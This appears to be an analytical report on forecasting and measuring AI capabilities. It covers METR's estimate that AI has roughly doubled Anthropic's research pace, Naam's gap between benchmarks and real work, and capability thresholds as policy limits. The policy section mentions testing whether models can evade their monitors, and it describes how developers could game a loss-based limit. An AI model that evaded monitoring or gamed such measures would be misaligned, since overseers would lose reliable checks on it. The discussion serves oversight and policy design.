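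Real bottlenecks are rarely so strict. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if coding had been half the job and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even coding that took no time could at most double the output of both. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that staff use extra code in place of something else, for example by testing many ideas instead of choosing a few carefully.

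Kwa calculates that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every economic model considered. The calculation assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Testing forecasts on later models

Forecasters can backtest a method by fitting it to older models and predicting the known results of newer ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of predicting agents' benchmark scores. One-step methods predict the score directly from training compute or release date. Two-step methods first predict a general measure, either the first principal component of many benchmarks or an Elo rating from users' votes, and then predict the agent's score from that.

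One forecasting method predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then uses that rating to predict its scores on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Using a general measure like Elo helps because many models have a rating but few have scores on a new agent test, so only the second step has to rely on scarce data.

The second step can fail because it assumes a stable relationship between general capability and the ability being forecast. If Elo rises by 100 points a year, and each 100-point rise has come with a 15-point gain on an agent test, the forecast is a gain of 15 points a year on that test. But if developers start training specifically for agent work, test scores might rise by 30 points in a year while Elo still rises by 100. A backtest on models from before that change would not reveal this problem.

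Apollo Research's summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gives two forecasts for each test. The lower one assumes that nobody has optimised the agent's harness (its prompts, tools and supporting software), and the higher one assumes that someone has. Giving both is sensible because the same model can score very differently with different harnesses, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

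*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests forecasts separately on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers estimate the score that only the top 2% of finished models should exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. At $10^{24}$ calculations, that score is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA. The researchers divide the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fit the estimates to one period and check them on the next.

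If the boundary held, 98% of the newer models would score at or below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR). On MATH, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than expected, because the attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising. The attainable score also rose on IFEval, but by less.

Two points is a looser standard than it seems, because if 96% of models fell below the boundary instead of the expected 98%, twice as many as expected would be above it. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Each period after the first lasted only three months, and the checks covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already reached. This is good evidence for forecasts a few months ahead on four of the benchmarks, but it doesn't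 support forecasts several years ahead.

The results also suggest why mathematics was different. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, models straight out of pretraining were already close to the boundary. On MATH and IFEval they were well below it, so later training accounted for much of the score, and that training was improving. A forecaster who applied one compute-based rule to every benchmark would have predicted knowledge scores well but underestimated mathematics scores.

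### The case for a single index

A single index such as the ECI can outlast the benchmarks it combines and can reveal a change in the pace of progress sooner than a single benchmark. If 16 benchmarks each have an independent error of 4 points, their average has an error of 1 point, so a change too small to see on any one benchmark can show up in the average.

METR used an index in this way when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give these figures:

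| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Brinsa explains that most of the other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed fit the data about equally well. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 therefore more fairly reflects what the index can establish.

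METR's judgement also drew on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of this evidence to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR's estimate that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

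Anthropic's index gave an early signal of acceleration, but the size of the change took longer to establish. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was close to the existing trend in time horizons. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, a gain that had previously taken about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic estimated at the time that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. A single surprising model could be consistent with either estimate.

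Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old speed, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old speed also fits well. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, but perhaps by less than the headline figure.

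The cause of the acceleration is less certain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by looking at each developer separately. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company had one acceleration of about the same size, so Anthropic's may have come from benefiting later from large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than from AI helping with research.

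This explanation would also help explain the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because their earlier trend already included OpenAI's acceleration. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI was the main cause by October 2026. Future trajectories could help decide between the two accounts. If AI assistance is the cause, progress should keep getting faster as the assistants improve, including at OpenAI. If the cause was a new training method, each company's trend should settle at its new speed.

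If AI did double the speed of progress, it must have accelerated the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Let compute contribute $g_c$ to yearly growth and algorithms $g_a$. If total growth doubles and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must contribute

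$$2(g_c + g_a) - g_c = 2g_a + g_c$$

This is three times $g_a$ if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if compute contributed a third. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas become harder to find, today it might take about ten times as much.

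Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* likewise estimates that researchers working four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

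### Naam's objection

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Two weeks later, Naam argued that forecasts based on such tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Naam reports a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google, both at 80% reliability. Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, and finds gaps of 111-fold and 114-fold.

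Naam also inferred an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September. That is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. The 33-fold figure is fairer for judging benchmarks because it compares the same models on both kinds of work. The 133-fold figure also includes differences between OpenAI's models and the frontier.

In an addendum, Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Converting it into hours adds error, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. A shift of that size would still leave a 14-fold gap.

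Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This would matter for a forecast of the whole field, but it can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark results suggest.

The reply about impossible tasks is more powerful. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a fault without access to the faulty system. Any such tasks lower the success rate at every length, and they have an enormous effect on an 80% horizon. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the horizons shrink as follows:

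| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

If 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone would produce almost the whole 33-fold gap. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks affect 50% horizons much less, and there the gap is still roughly 20-fold (a working week on METR's tasks against a little over two hours on OpenAI's). Naam is therefore right that real work lags far behind, even if the 80% figures overstate by how much.

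The claim about slower growth also depends on the level of reliability required. OpenAI's published success rates imply that the 50% horizon on its internal work doubled about every five months between March and October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough extrapolations, especially at 80%, because the rates come from tasks of two to eight hours. But they suggest that agents have become much better at finishing some long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

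A forecast of when AI could complete month-long projects, or about 160 hours of work, would depend on which trend the forecaster extended. On prepared tasks, starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 160 hours in about 7 months. On OpenAI's delegated work, starting from 2.2 hours and doubling every five months, it would take about 31 months. Neither date is reliable, but averaging them would hide an important difference of about two years.

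### Choosing between two systems

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The dominant system then ranks higher under any positive weighting of the dimensions. Stretching an axis doesn't change which system dominates, so dominance avoids Lewis's objection to the units. But dominance becomes rare as the number of axes grows. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each of $n$ unrelated axes, the chance that one of them dominated would be $2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 512 with ten axes. Real scores are correlated, which makes dominance more common than that, but the best systems tend to have different strengths.

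Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly equal ECI scores, yet Hong found Fable 17 points ahead on Epoch AI's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra came first overall on another new test of professional work, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. But the paper describes Astra as bad at software engineering.

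Kan and colleagues, who work at the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, focus on fields where customers will pay for the best models, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated there. They therefore leave out government and real estate, despite those fields' share of the economy. This is reasonable for investors who want to follow the frontier, but it makes the overall ranking a poor guide for a government office.

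When neither system dominates, weights decide the ranking. If one system leads by $a$ points on the first axis and the other leads by $b$ on the second, the first system has the higher weighted average only if the weight on its axis is above

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

In Lee's comparison of the previous generation, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by three points in software, while GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. If GPT-6 Astra led by five points in mathematics, it would be the better choice for anyone who gave mathematics more than 37.5% of the weight and software the rest. A software company would probably give mathematics less weight than that.

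Index publishers make this choice for their readers and can change it. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that an earlier version of one independent index had Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61, but the current version scores both models at 53. Price is another dimension. The two companies charged the same price per token, but the same task cost twice as much with one model as with the other.

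Even when people agree on a system's scores, its value to an organisation depends on that organisation's mix of tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats this as an information problem, because users need to know how reliable a system is on their own tasks but usually see only its average quality. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $200. System X is right on 95% of coding tasks and 60% of judgement tasks, and system Y is right on 80% of both. On average, X then gains $85 per coding task and loses $20 per judgement task, while Y gains $40 per task of either kind.

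| Average value per task | 80% coding, 20% judgement | 20% coding, 80% judgement |
|---|---|---|
| X for everything | $64 | $1 |
| Y for everything | $40 | $40 |
| X for coding only, people do the rest | $68 | $17 |
| X for coding, Y for judgement | $76 | $49 |

The first organisation should prefer X and the second should prefer Y. If one system has to do everything, X is the better choice only when coding makes up more than 57% of the tasks. Knowing where X fails is worth $16 per task to the second organisation, which can then keep judgement tasks away from it. Both organisations do best by using both systems, but only if someone can tell coding tasks from judgement tasks and neither kind depends on the other. A single project that mixes coding and judgement at every step would lose much of this benefit.

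### Capability measures as policy thresholds

Developers and governments can also set a threshold on a capability measure, above which a developer has to stop or add safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

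Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its own loss figures and explaining why loss is inadequate as a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
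| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Nearly all the progress from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which the loss figure doesn't reflect. Such a limit could encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. Perplexity, a common way of expressing loss, is

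$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token (a word or part of a word) of a text. If a model never writes the letter Z, it gives some tokens a probability of zero, and its perplexity becomes infinite. By this measure an otherwise brilliant model would look hopeless. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one.

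Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, especially alongside other measures. That seems right as long as nobody assumes that low-risk pretraining guarantees a low-risk finished model.

Under Kaplan's alternative, developers would give the finished model a capability score such as the ECI, test directly whether it can evade the systems meant to monitor it, and estimate how much AI has sped up AI research. Faisal adds that outside auditors would work inside the companies, because they can't test unreleased models from outside. These three measurements would cover what loss leaves out, and the monitoring tests would measure a danger that a general capability score can't show.

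An average capability score could still trigger a limit too late or too early. In the opening example, the index reached 160 hours after 18 months, which is 10 months too late for a danger that requires only ability A and 30 months too early for one that requires both abilities. A limit aimed at cyberattacks should therefore apply to cyber skills separately, even if the model's other abilities are modest. A limit aimed at fully automated research should account for the weakest essential ability and whether people or tools can make up for it.

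Recalculating an index can also move a model across a limit. For example, Epoch AI's revision of Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166 would have made the model prohibited under a limit of 165. A workable rule would have to specify the version of the index in advance.

Under Anthropic's existing policy, a lot can depend on measurement error. The policy sets a threshold that is met when overall capability progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

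In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and reads METR's later evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. The AECI can't settle the question, because its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would already have triggered a rule based on the upper end but not one based on the lower end. For an early warning, acting on the upper end makes more sense, since the purpose is to prepare before the danger is certain.

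Some proposals rely less on capability scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Regulators then wouldn't need to agree on a capability score, but they would have to decide which work counts as capability research, and companies would have a reason to relabel that work. Westover and Sheffield would rather limit some harmless work than leave some capability research unrestricted.
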